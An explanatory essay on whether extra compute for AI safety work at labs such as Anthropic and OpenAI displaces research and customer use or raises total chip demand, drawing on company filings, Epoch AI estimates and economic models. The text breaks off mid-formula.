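# Does more compute for AI safety work displace other AI development or raise total compute demand?

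## What AI labs use compute for and how much goes to safety work

*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The industry measures it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in money spent on the chips. AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use compute to train new models, run experiments and serve customers, as well as for safety work, which aims to keep the models from causing harm.

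These activities can run on much the same hardware, so a lab could shift compute from one to another. One view is that more safety work takes compute from other uses, which slows research or makes customers wait. Another is that labs buy more chips when their needs grow, so safety work adds to total chip demand and takes little from anything else. A third is that the answer depends on whether the compute is taken from research or from serving customers. Some proposals for regulating AI would set a minimum for safety compute, and the burden of such a rule depends heavily on which view is right.

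A model begins with pre-training, a very long run in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is everything labs do after that to train and test the model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Customers pay for a lot of it, but labs also run models internally, for instance as agents that write code and launch experiments with little supervision. Capability research covers the experiments and training labs do to make their models more capable.

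Safety work comes in several kinds:

- Alignment training is post-training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.
- In red-teaming, people or other models attack a model on purpose to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it.
- Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does.
- Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct.
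- Monitoring sets another program, often a smaller model, to watch a model while it works.

Most safety work looks like other AI work at the chip level. Evaluations and monitoring are largely inference, and an alignment run looks like any other post-training run unless somebody has labelled it. This is one reason good figures are so scarce.

### Shares, amounts and what would have happened otherwise

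A *share* is a percentage of a lab's compute, while an *amount* is a number of chip-hours. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety. A year later it has 120 units and uses 12 for safety. The safety share has doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the amount left for other uses has also grown, from 95 units to 108. Shares add up to 100 percent, so a larger share for safety means a smaller share for something else. When total compute is growing, however, the amount used for safety can rise without reducing the amount used for anything else.

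Safety work can also get more compute while its share stays constant, if the lab's total compute grows. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab whose stock of chips doubles every six months. If that lab keeps safety at 5 percent, its safety work has twice as much compute after six months, without anyone having decided to favour it.

Anthropic's accounts show that an activity's share of compute spending can fall while the amount spent on it rises. The company published them in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a firm files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at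 most 27 percent a year later. Over the same year, spending on serving those customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion.

The growth in spending doesn't show whether research took compute away from customers. Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had available, so they would presumably have got more if research had used less. Whether they lost anything depends on how much they would otherwise have had, which can't be observed.

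The same goes for safety work. *Displacement* means that other uses get less compute than they would have had without the extra safety work. *Expansion* means that the lab obtains more compute in total than it would have had without it. Go back to the lab that grew from 100 units to 120, and suppose that safety would otherwise have stayed at 5 units. The extra safety work then comes to 7 units. Where those 7 units came from depends on how many chips the lab would have bought anyway:

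| Total compute without the extra safety work | Other uses would have had | Displacement (other uses actually had 108) | Expansion (the total was actually 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 115 | 7 | 0 |
| 116 | 111 | 3 | 4 |
| 113 | 108 | 0 | 7 |

Displacement and expansion add up to 7 in every row, because the extra safety compute must equal what the other uses lost plus what the lab's total gained. An outsider who sees only the before and after figures can't tell the three rows apart, since in each one safety work went from 5 units to 12 and other uses went from 95 to 108. Totals outside the table are also possible. If the extra safety work made the models easier to sell, the lab might have bought only 110 units without it, and the other uses would have gained 3 units because of it.

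The baseline of 5 units is also partly a judgement. If we assume safety would have kept its 5 percent share as the lab grew, the baseline is 6 units, and the extra safety work comes to 6 units instead of 7. Any claim that safety compute did or didn't displace other work depends on a baseline, so it's worth asking which one was used.

### How labs divide their compute

Labs have said little publicly about how they divide their compute, and some may not keep detailed accounts. Anthropic's registration statement, as Gan quotes it, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

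Many of the outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Gan cites its estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending from press reports. One report put spending on model training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treated as all of the company's research and development compute. The same report put revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40 percent, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Research and development therefore took about 60 percent of the combined $6.8 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports rarely make clear what each accounting line contains.

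The registration statement gives firmer numbers, though they measure something slightly different. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, covers research and model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. Tom's Hardware also subtracted the cost of free users, which it estimated at no more than $640 million in the first half of 2026. This leaves at least $5.93 billion of an $8.95 billion bill, about 66 percent, for training, research and internal use.

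Epoch AI's 60 percent figure for 2025 was close to what the accounts later showed. The trend across the industry is less clear. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while the part of Anthropic's spending that did not go to serving paying customers was rising by 2026. All these figures are in dollars and include safety work somewhere in the research total.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies and finds that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, for generating synthetic training data and for models that the companies never released.

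The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the companies' IPO filings. They estimated the cost of each final run by dividing the number of calculations it needed by the speed chips reach in practice, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough guess for one model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12 percent without the Hailuo family. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. Still, final runs took well under half of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

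If a safety team at a lab like these asks for more chips, it would most likely compete with other experiments, many of them small enough to postpone. It would be much less likely to displace the large training run for a named model.

Some of a lab's chips are idle at a given moment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard form for labs to report how they use their compute, with a line for idle capacity that covers spare machines, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Safety work that runs on idle chips takes nothing from other uses and adds nothing to the total, so it falls outside the sum in the table above. The size of the idle share at any real lab is unknown, since the percentages in the paper's sample form are invented for illustration.

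### How much goes to safety

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic published the measurement in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that offers the public three measures of AI development, including how compute is allocated. No other lab seems to have published a comparable figure.

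The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. If research and development took about two thirds of all Anthropic's compute, as the accounts suggest, safety research took around 4 percent of the total.

The same figures give a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute for safety work. Gan reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense came to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $430 million a week. About $285 million of that, or two thirds, is for research and development, and 6 percent of the $285 million is about $17 million a week for safety. The estimate combines a safety share from one week in July with accounts that end in June, and the company's definition of "AI research and development" may be narrower than the accounting category. By Denain and Wu's count, MiniMax spent $141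 million on research and development compute in a whole year. At $17 million a week, Anthropic would spend that much on safety compute in a little over eight weeks.

The 6 percent figure covers only one week, and a lab's mix of work can swing from week to week, for example when a large training run starts or ends. Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels, meaning that Anthropic's own staff or systems sorted the jobs into safety and everything else as well as they could. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to check measurements of this kind.

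Labeling compute as safety or capability work is the harder problem, because a lot of work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition of capability work. They want one that companies cannot easily game, and they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than let a capability project pass as safety work. Both proposals come from people who want to slow AI development by limiting capability compute, so they have reason to define safety work narrowly. Under either proposal, Anthropic's safety share would probably be below 6 percent.

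Other omissions lower the figure instead. Labs run classifiers, small models that check customers' requests and the answers for misuse. These use chips whenever customers use the labs' models. Dean and Larsen list them separately from research. A measure that covers only research and development presumably leaves them out, although they are safety compute in the ordinary sense. Including them would raise the amount, perhaps by a lot, but no lab has published how much compute they use.

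Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, so a low share of compute for safety is weak evidence of neglect. An interpretability team may have all the chips it can use and still need far less compute than a pre-training run. The share also can't show that safety teams had enough, because it doesn't reflect how much they asked for.

In the same week, about 12 percent of the research compute that AI agents directed went to safety projects, twice the overall rate. The share in the rest of the research compute was therefore below 6 percent. Safety experiments may be smaller and easier to hand over to an agent, or safety teams may have started using agents sooner. Anthropic's numbers fit either explanation.

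Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that labs should regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors should verify the reports. A series of these reports would show whether the safety share was rising and which other shares were falling, but not how much compute the lab would have bought without the safety work.

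### Staff and publications as stand-ins

When compute figures are missing, people often count safety staff or safety papers instead. Headcount is reasonable evidence of whether a lab has a substantial safety team and whether that team is growing faster than the rest of the company. It also roughly indicates how many projects the lab can think up and supervise at once.

The share of a lab's researchers who work on safety is a poor guide to safety's share of compute. In a lab where one researcher in ten works on safety, safety takes about 5 percent of the research compute if each safety researcher uses half as much as a colleague in capability research, and about 18 percent if each uses twice as much. Anthropic's remark about the modest needs of safety research suggests that the first case is more typical, and that staff counts tend to overstate the compute share.

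Staff also cost AI labs less than compute does. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research and development compute as on its employees in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much in the first half of that year. Headcount is also becoming a weaker guide to how much compute a lab uses. Anthropic estimates, according to Infobae, that its model Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026. A researcher running many agents can use far more compute than the same researcher could a few years ago, and staff counts don't include the agents.

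Publication counts are an even weaker guide to compute. They show which topics a lab's researchers work on and what the lab is willing to release, usually some months after the work was done. A paper that needed only a laptop counts the same as one that needed thousands of AI chips for weeks. Much safety work also never becomes a paper. Monitoring, for example, runs whenever a model is in use and mostly produces logs.

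## The case that safety work takes compute from other uses

A lab can use each chip-hour only once, so a thousand chips on a red-teaming run can't train a model or answer customers during that time. Over short periods, it's hard to dispute that safety work displaces other uses. Anthropic told investors that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to Tom's Hardware. The company had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so a busy quarter brought in more revenue but not many more chips.

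Even with a limited number of chips, safety teams could get more compute without displacing much of value if some chips were idle or running work that few people wanted. The strongest version of the case therefore adds that a well-run lab already has a good use for every hour of compute and that its customers are waiting for more. Under those conditions, extra safety work has to displace something the lab values.

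### How a lab should divide a fixed pool

Economists' standard rule for dividing a fixed amount among competing uses rests on *marginal value*, which here means what one more unit of compute adds when a lab gives it to a particular use. Marginal value usually falls as a use gets more compute. A lab runs its most promising experiments first, so the hundredth tends to add less than the tenth. Compute for serving customers also adds less as it grows if the lab serves the best-paying work first.

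If one more unit of compute would be worth $5 million in research and $3 million in serving customers, moving a unit from customers to research gains the lab $2 million. Each move narrows the gap, because the next unit is worth slightly less in research and slightly more in serving customers. The lab does best if it keeps moving compute until one more unit would be worth the same in every use.

In symbols, write r, s and c for the compute that goes to research, safety and customers, and K for the total. R(r), S(s) and C(c) are the values the lab gets from each. The lab wants the largest possible R(r) + S(s) + C(c) while r + s + c = K, and it gets there when

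R′(r) = S′(s) = C′(c) = λ

The prime marks a marginal value. λ is the value to the lab of one more unit of compute, which economists call the shadow price. As an exception, a use gets no compute if its first unit is worth less than λ.

If a lab follows this rule, a safety team can't take over compute that was being wasted, because even the least useful experiment still running is worth about λ per hour of compute, the same as the last hour spent serving customers. A small shift towards safety loses the lab little on balance, because the last hour of safety compute was also worth about λ. Larger shifts lose more, because each further hour would have been worth more in its previous use and is worth less in safety.

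These are the lab's own valuations. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people outside the lab, so a lab that follows the rule for its own purposes will probably give safety less compute than the public would want. A regulator could have good reason to demand more, but if the pool is fixed, the extra compute would still come out of other uses.

Here is an illustrative example. A lab has 100 units of compute and splits them 50 for research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, which is the split that Gan uses as a starting point. It then raises safety to 15 units. The other uses had 95 units between them and now have 85. If they keep their old proportions, each is left with 85/95 of what it had:

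| Use | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 50 | 44.7 | down about 10.5% |
| Safety | 5 | 15 | up 200% |
| Customers | 45 | 40.3 | down about 10.5% |

Equal percentage cuts are an assumption. They follow from the rule if returns diminish in the same way in both uses, for example if the value of each grows with the square root of its compute. If returns diminish differently, the lab should cut one use by a larger percentage than the other.

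Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, the 10.5 percent loss of compute in the example would slow research by about 5.4 percent, and a year-long project would take about three weeks longer. Nobody has measured this relationship well at a real lab, and the delay would be longer if research depended more heavily on compute.

### Why a shortage makes each chip-hour more expensive

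When chips are easy to get, extra compute for safety work costs a lab no more than the market price. Suppose a lab can rent a chip for $2 an hour and earn $6 an hour by using it to serve customers. The lab should keep renting chips until the last chip-hour earns only about $2. If a safety team then needs another chip-hour, the lab can rent it for $2 without taking compute from customers.

If the lab can't rent more chips, it can't serve every customer who would pay $6 for a chip-hour. Each chip-hour that goes to safety instead costs the lab $6 in lost sales, although the lab pays only $2 to rent it. Taking the hour from research would cost the lab about as much. Under the equal-value rule, the last hour of research is also worth about $6 to the lab, or the lab would already have moved it to customers.

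The labs' own statements suggest that this is roughly their situation. Anthropic's registration statement describes a "single, fungible pool" of compute, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. The pool has to supply research, model development, customers and internal use, and the company says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, as Gan reports. In an earlier draft of the statement, the company told investors to expect demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

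OpenAI told investors in a memo that compute capacity now limits its product, according to Exame's *OpenAI diz a investidores que superou Anthropic em poder computacional* (2026).

Companies that are raising money have a reason to say they are short of chips, because it implies strong demand for their products. OpenAI also meant its memo to show that it had more compute than Anthropic. Still, a company can be sued over false statements in a registration document, and customers have felt the shortage. In April 2026, paying users of Anthropic's models were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

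The labs could shorten the queue by charging more, so the rationing is partly their choice. They may be holding prices down to keep customers from moving to a rival. The queue shows that some customers would buy more compute at today's prices, but it doesn't show how high a price they would pay.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the gap between the two values. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs, or about $5.50 after fees to sales partners and marketing. If Anthropic moved a dollar's worth of compute from paying customers to safety and lost sales at that average rate, it would give up about $5.50.

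The true figure is probably lower, because $5.50 is an average and the rule concerns the last hour. The customers Anthropic hasn't yet served may be worth less than those it already has. Some customers pay a flat monthly fee, so giving them more compute brings in no immediate revenue, although it may stop them from cancelling.

The prices labs pay for extra chips also support this case. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts supply, and it told investors that this compute "typically carries a higher cost per unit". It has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A company that pays a premium for extra compute presumably thinks it is worth at least that price.

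Calling compute "fungible" is a slight overstatement. Anthropic runs on four families of chips, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and engineers have to adapt software to run well on a different family. The company also warns investors that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly. A safety team therefore can't use just any free chip, and a chip it gives up may not be much use to customers.

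### Who decides which work gets the chips

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute among training, research and customers. Most of what outsiders know about such decisions concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

OpenAI's research and product groups were already fighting over chips in 2023, according to an email by Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. According to the summary of the email in BestHub's *OpenAI's Internal Power Struggle*, the product group needed chips for ChatGPT and for the service that other companies build on, while the researchers wanted an almost unlimited number.

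Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leaders reset compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

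Kahn's sources said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the team's two leaders, was the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute. After he stopped working at the company, the team had nobody who could do that.

In early 2026, OpenAI researchers were still applying to top executives, now for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, often got no credits or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January 2026 after leaders rejected appeals for more compute and staff. Tworek wanted to work on models that keep learning after training, but the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought OpenAI's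 existing approach was more promising.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research and still refuse requests from particular teams, especially those that executives think are on the wrong track.

Safety research would do badly in this kind of contest. When a big training run loses chips, a release slips and the whole company knows. Customers who lose capacity complain the same day. An interpretability project that loses chips finishes later, and people outside the team may never notice. The benefits of safety research are also harder to put in a budget request, since a successful project often prevents something that might not have happened anyway.

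Safety work tied to a release probably gets compute more easily. If a lab won't ship a model until its evaluations are finished, a shortage of chips for the evaluations delays the launch, so executives have a reason to find more.

Having a product doesn't always secure a team enough resources, however. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, also felt short of resources, according to The Irish Times, and OpenAI later gave up video generation altogether. Greg Brockman, the company's president, explained the choice to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI's two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and Brockman didn't expect to have enough compute even for those, so lower priorities had to be delayed or dropped.

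These accounts support the claim that compute was scarce, because executives with plenty of idle chips would have had little reason to refuse a small team. But the Superalignment team displaced very little other work, because the executives wouldn't let it. The accounts are therefore better evidence of which uses a lab favors when compute is scarce than of what it gives up when safety work gets more compute.

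### Race models start from the trade-off

Researchers have also built mathematical models of competition between AI developers, and in these models safety slows a developer down. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

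The model defines a team's score as its capability minus its safety level, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. If two teams both have a capability of 0.8, and one chooses a safety level of 0.5 while the other chooses 0.4, the more careful team scores 0.3 and loses to its rival, which scores 0.4.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn use a similar structure in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. As Gan describes it, firms or a single planner choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. In Gan's own model, the total can grow, but safety rules cannot change how fast. Gan lists this as a limitation, and notes that modelling the effect of regulation on compute demand would require including investment, construction time and customer revenue.

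These models are useful for working out what follows if the trade-off exists. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, find that adding more teams to a race can make a disaster more likely, since each team has more reason to skimp on safety. But the models can't be evidence that the trade-off exists, because they assume it. Similarly, a model in which a lab automatically bought one more chip for every chip its safety team used would show no displacement, but that wouldn't be evidence that safety work adds to total compute demand.

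*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) leaves slightly more room for total compute to change. According to Gan, developers in its model buy compute and then split it between safety and performance, so they could in principle change the total.

### What if the pool grows or the work is worth little?

The most common reply is that a pool of compute that is fixed today can grow by next year. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about four times the rate at which Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

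Suppose the lab in the example grows on this scale, from 100 units to 400, and raises safety's share from 5 to 15 percent. Safety then gets 60 units, and the other uses get 340, up from 95.

But if safety had stayed at 5 percent, the other uses would have had 380 units, so they have lost 40, again about 10.5 percent. Growth by itself makes the loss easier to bear but doesn't reduce the percentage lost. To refute the displacement view, someone would have to show that the lab ordered more chips because it planned more safety work. Anthropic's explanation to investors doesn't settle this, since the company cites a general scarcity of computing power as the reason for its commitments and doesn't divide them by purpose.

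Short-term compute is a more direct challenge to this argument. If a lab can always buy another hour at a premium, extra safety work costs it money but takes no compute from research or customers. Anthropic does buy such compute, so its pool isn't completely fixed even within a year. But its customers were still waiting, so either it couldn't find enough chips or it didn't think the remaining demand was worth the price. In the first case, a safety team that needs more chips faces the same shortage. In the second, the lab could buy chips for safety if it thought the work was worth the premium.

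Another reply is that safety's share is small enough to come from idle chips or unimportant work. A lab that followed the equal-value rule would have no unimportant work to cut, but real labs don't follow it precisely. They set budgets once a quarter, and the allocations depend partly on who argues well. OpenAI's flex compute was capacity left unassigned in the quarterly budget. Customer demand also rises and falls over the day, so a lab may be able to run some safety experiments at night on chips that served customers in the afternoon.

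This reply is plausible for research projects that can wait and that take a few percent of the total, but less so for monitoring, which has to run at the same time as whatever it monitors. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Applied to all 50 units of research in the example, that overhead would use 10 units, as much as the whole increase in safety compute. A lab is unlikely to find that much compute in spare hours.

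People who work on AI safety disagree about what the small share means. Some think it reflects a sensible bargain that benefits both sides. They argue that researchers who build more capable models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but mind much less if a safety team takes 5 percent of the compute and works out of their way. That compute would have sped the researchers up only very slightly, but it is an enormous amount for the safety team.

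Critics of the bargain answer that a safety team which never affects the release schedule is mainly good publicity for the lab. They think labs tolerate safety teams only as long as they use few resources, and that the fate of Superalignment shows what happens when a team is owed enough compute to delay something. Defenders reply that a trade can be good for both sides without slowing anyone down. They also blame Superalignment's fate on the fight over OpenAI's board in November 2023, in which Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, and argue that the bad publicity from breaking the promise hurt the company more than making the promise had helped it.

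Kahn's reporting offers some support to each side. Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after the board fight, but another said the trouble had been there from the start. One team at one company can't show how labs in general would behave. Both sides agree that compute for safety takes something from other work, and that the loss is small at around 5 percent. They disagree about whether a lab would accept the loss at 15 or 20 percent without being forced to.

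## The case that labs buy more compute when their needs grow

The displacement case assumes that a lab has a fixed amount of compute. That is nearly true over a few weeks, but the lab chose the amount earlier, when it placed its orders. On the expansion view, a lab that needs more compute for safety work usually orders more chips instead of cutting back its other work.

### How much compute a lab should buy

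With a fixed pool, a lab does best when one more unit of compute is worth the same in every use. A lab that can buy more must also decide how big the pool should be. If a unit costs p, the lab gains by buying another as long as that unit is worth more than p to it, and it should stop when the last unit is worth just p. In the symbols used for the fixed pool, the lab now wants the largest possible R(r) + S(s) + C(c) − p(r + s + c), and it gets there when

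R′(r) = S′(s) = C′(c) = p

The market price p replaces the shadow price λ. In a fixed pool, λ rises whenever one use needs more compute, so every other use has to shrink. If the lab is a small buyer, its purchases don't change p, so a new need in one use doesn't reduce the compute for the others.

Suppose a lab rents a million chip-hours a week at $2 each, and its safety team makes a good case for 50,000 more. The lab's least useful experiment is worth about $2 per chip-hour. Cancelling it would free a few chip-hours, but freeing more would mean cancelling more valuable work, while the lab can rent every extra chip-hour for $2. The lab does best to rent all 50,000 for $100,000 and leave its other work unchanged, so expansion is 50,000 chip-hours and displacement is zero.

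This argument applies even if safety work earns no money, as long as the lab wants the work done or is obliged to do it. The lab also has to be able to buy compute at a steady price and afford the bill, and the chips have to arrive in time to be useful.

Chip prices and funding don't look like obstacles to expanding safety work at its present scale. Anthropic's safety research used roughly $17 million of compute a week in mid-2026, so doubling it would add about $0.9 billion a year. The technology industry was spending about $700 billion a year on AI data centres, as Oreskovic reported in *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year* (2026). An order roughly a thousandth of that size would hardly move the price of chips.

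Anthropic could also pay for more compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the registration statement cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Labs can also borrow against the chips. Epoch AI describes an arrangement in which investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance chips for Anthropic.

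Labs have to order much of their compute before they know how much they will need. According to Axios, a lab that buys too much erodes its profit margins, and one that buys too little loses customers to its rivals. Labs therefore work from forecasts, which can include the safety work they expect to do, and they can also buy a reserve for needs they don't foresee. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data centre capacity to cover unexpected demand from products and research.

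### How fast spending has grown

Labs' spending on compute has grown so fast that their supply seems unlikely to be fixed, except over short periods. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and four times as much, $5.56 billion, in the same quarter of 2026. Gan points out that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs in that year, and that spending can grow at a different rate from physical compute because prices change.

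Anthropic's compute spending then jumped again, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose from 48 percent of $11.6 billion in revenue to 58 percent of $17 billion. Part of the increase came from higher prices, and the company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which costs it more than its multi-year deals. Even so, it chose to buy expensive compute and report a loss when it could have made do with what it had.

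OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing in total through 2030.

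Physical capacity grew as well. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI also converts the fleet into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By that measure, the fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million.

OpenAI got most of the compute for its new users by adding chips. Research took about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. Applying those shares to its fleet at the end of each year gives research about 290,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly a tripling. Compute for everything else, mostly serving users, grew about ninefold over the same period, from under 100,000 to about 870,000. These numbers are approximate because they apply shares of a full year's spending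 to capacity on a single day.

Research grew even with so many users to serve, which is a good reason to doubt that a lab's other uses of compute must shrink when one of them grows. Research might have grown faster still with fewer users, so this doesn't rule out some displacement.

### Who holds this view

The argument that compute orders follow needs comes mostly from executives explaining their own company's orders. When Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date to keep pace with our unprecedented growth". Rao said the compute was meant to serve more customers and keep Anthropic's models at the frontier. The company's annualized revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to over $30 billion.

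On Nvidia's earnings call for the last quarter of fiscal 2025, analysts asked whether cheaper ways of running AI would reduce demand for its chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, answered that there were now several scaling laws, or ways in which models get better as developers use more compute. According to Fierce Sensors, he included post-training among them and mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. Labs use this method partly to stop models from behaving badly, so some of the post-training in Huang's argument is also alignment training.

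Nvidia made the same point three quarters later, on its earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. An executive said the scaling laws for pre-training, post-training and inference "remain intact" and listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the model builders increasing their compute spending, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*.

Nvidia has an interest in the claim that labs buy more compute when their needs grow, since more than 91 percent of its sales come from data centres, according to Gizmodo's *'Compute Equals Revenues'*. Customers do keep buying, and Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106 percent in a year. But in Nvidia's announcement (2026), Huang explained that growth by saying "compute is revenue". If labs buy chips because chips earn money, they may not buy more for work that earns nothing.

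None of these people mentions safety work as a reason to buy more compute, and nobody seems to have published that argument. The closest thing is Anthropic's statement that money from its 2026 Series H funding round would support safety and interpretability, which the blogger eido-askayo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. This is weak evidence, because money from investors is pooled and Anthropic would presumably have done safety research without that round.

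### When safety takes a share of all compute

In the example of the 50,000 chip-hours, the safety team needed a set amount of compute. Some safety work is like that, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The tests need about the same amount of compute however much the lab uses for other things. Other safety work grows with everything else the lab does. Monitoring is the clearest case, because each extra hour of an agent's work needs extra monitoring. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety would also make safety compute grow with the lab's total.

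If safety takes a share, each unit of other compute becomes more expensive, and the lab may buy less of it. How much less depends on the lab's *price elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity it buys falls when the price rises by one percent. The calculation below does not come from a published source, but it uses only textbook economics.

Let s now stand for safety's share of the lab's total compute, and suppose the safety work earns the lab nothing. A unit of compute costs p. Only 1 − s of each unit is available for other uses, so to get one full unit for research or customers, the lab has to buy 1/(1 − s) units in total. Each unit of other compute therefore costs

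p/(1 − s)

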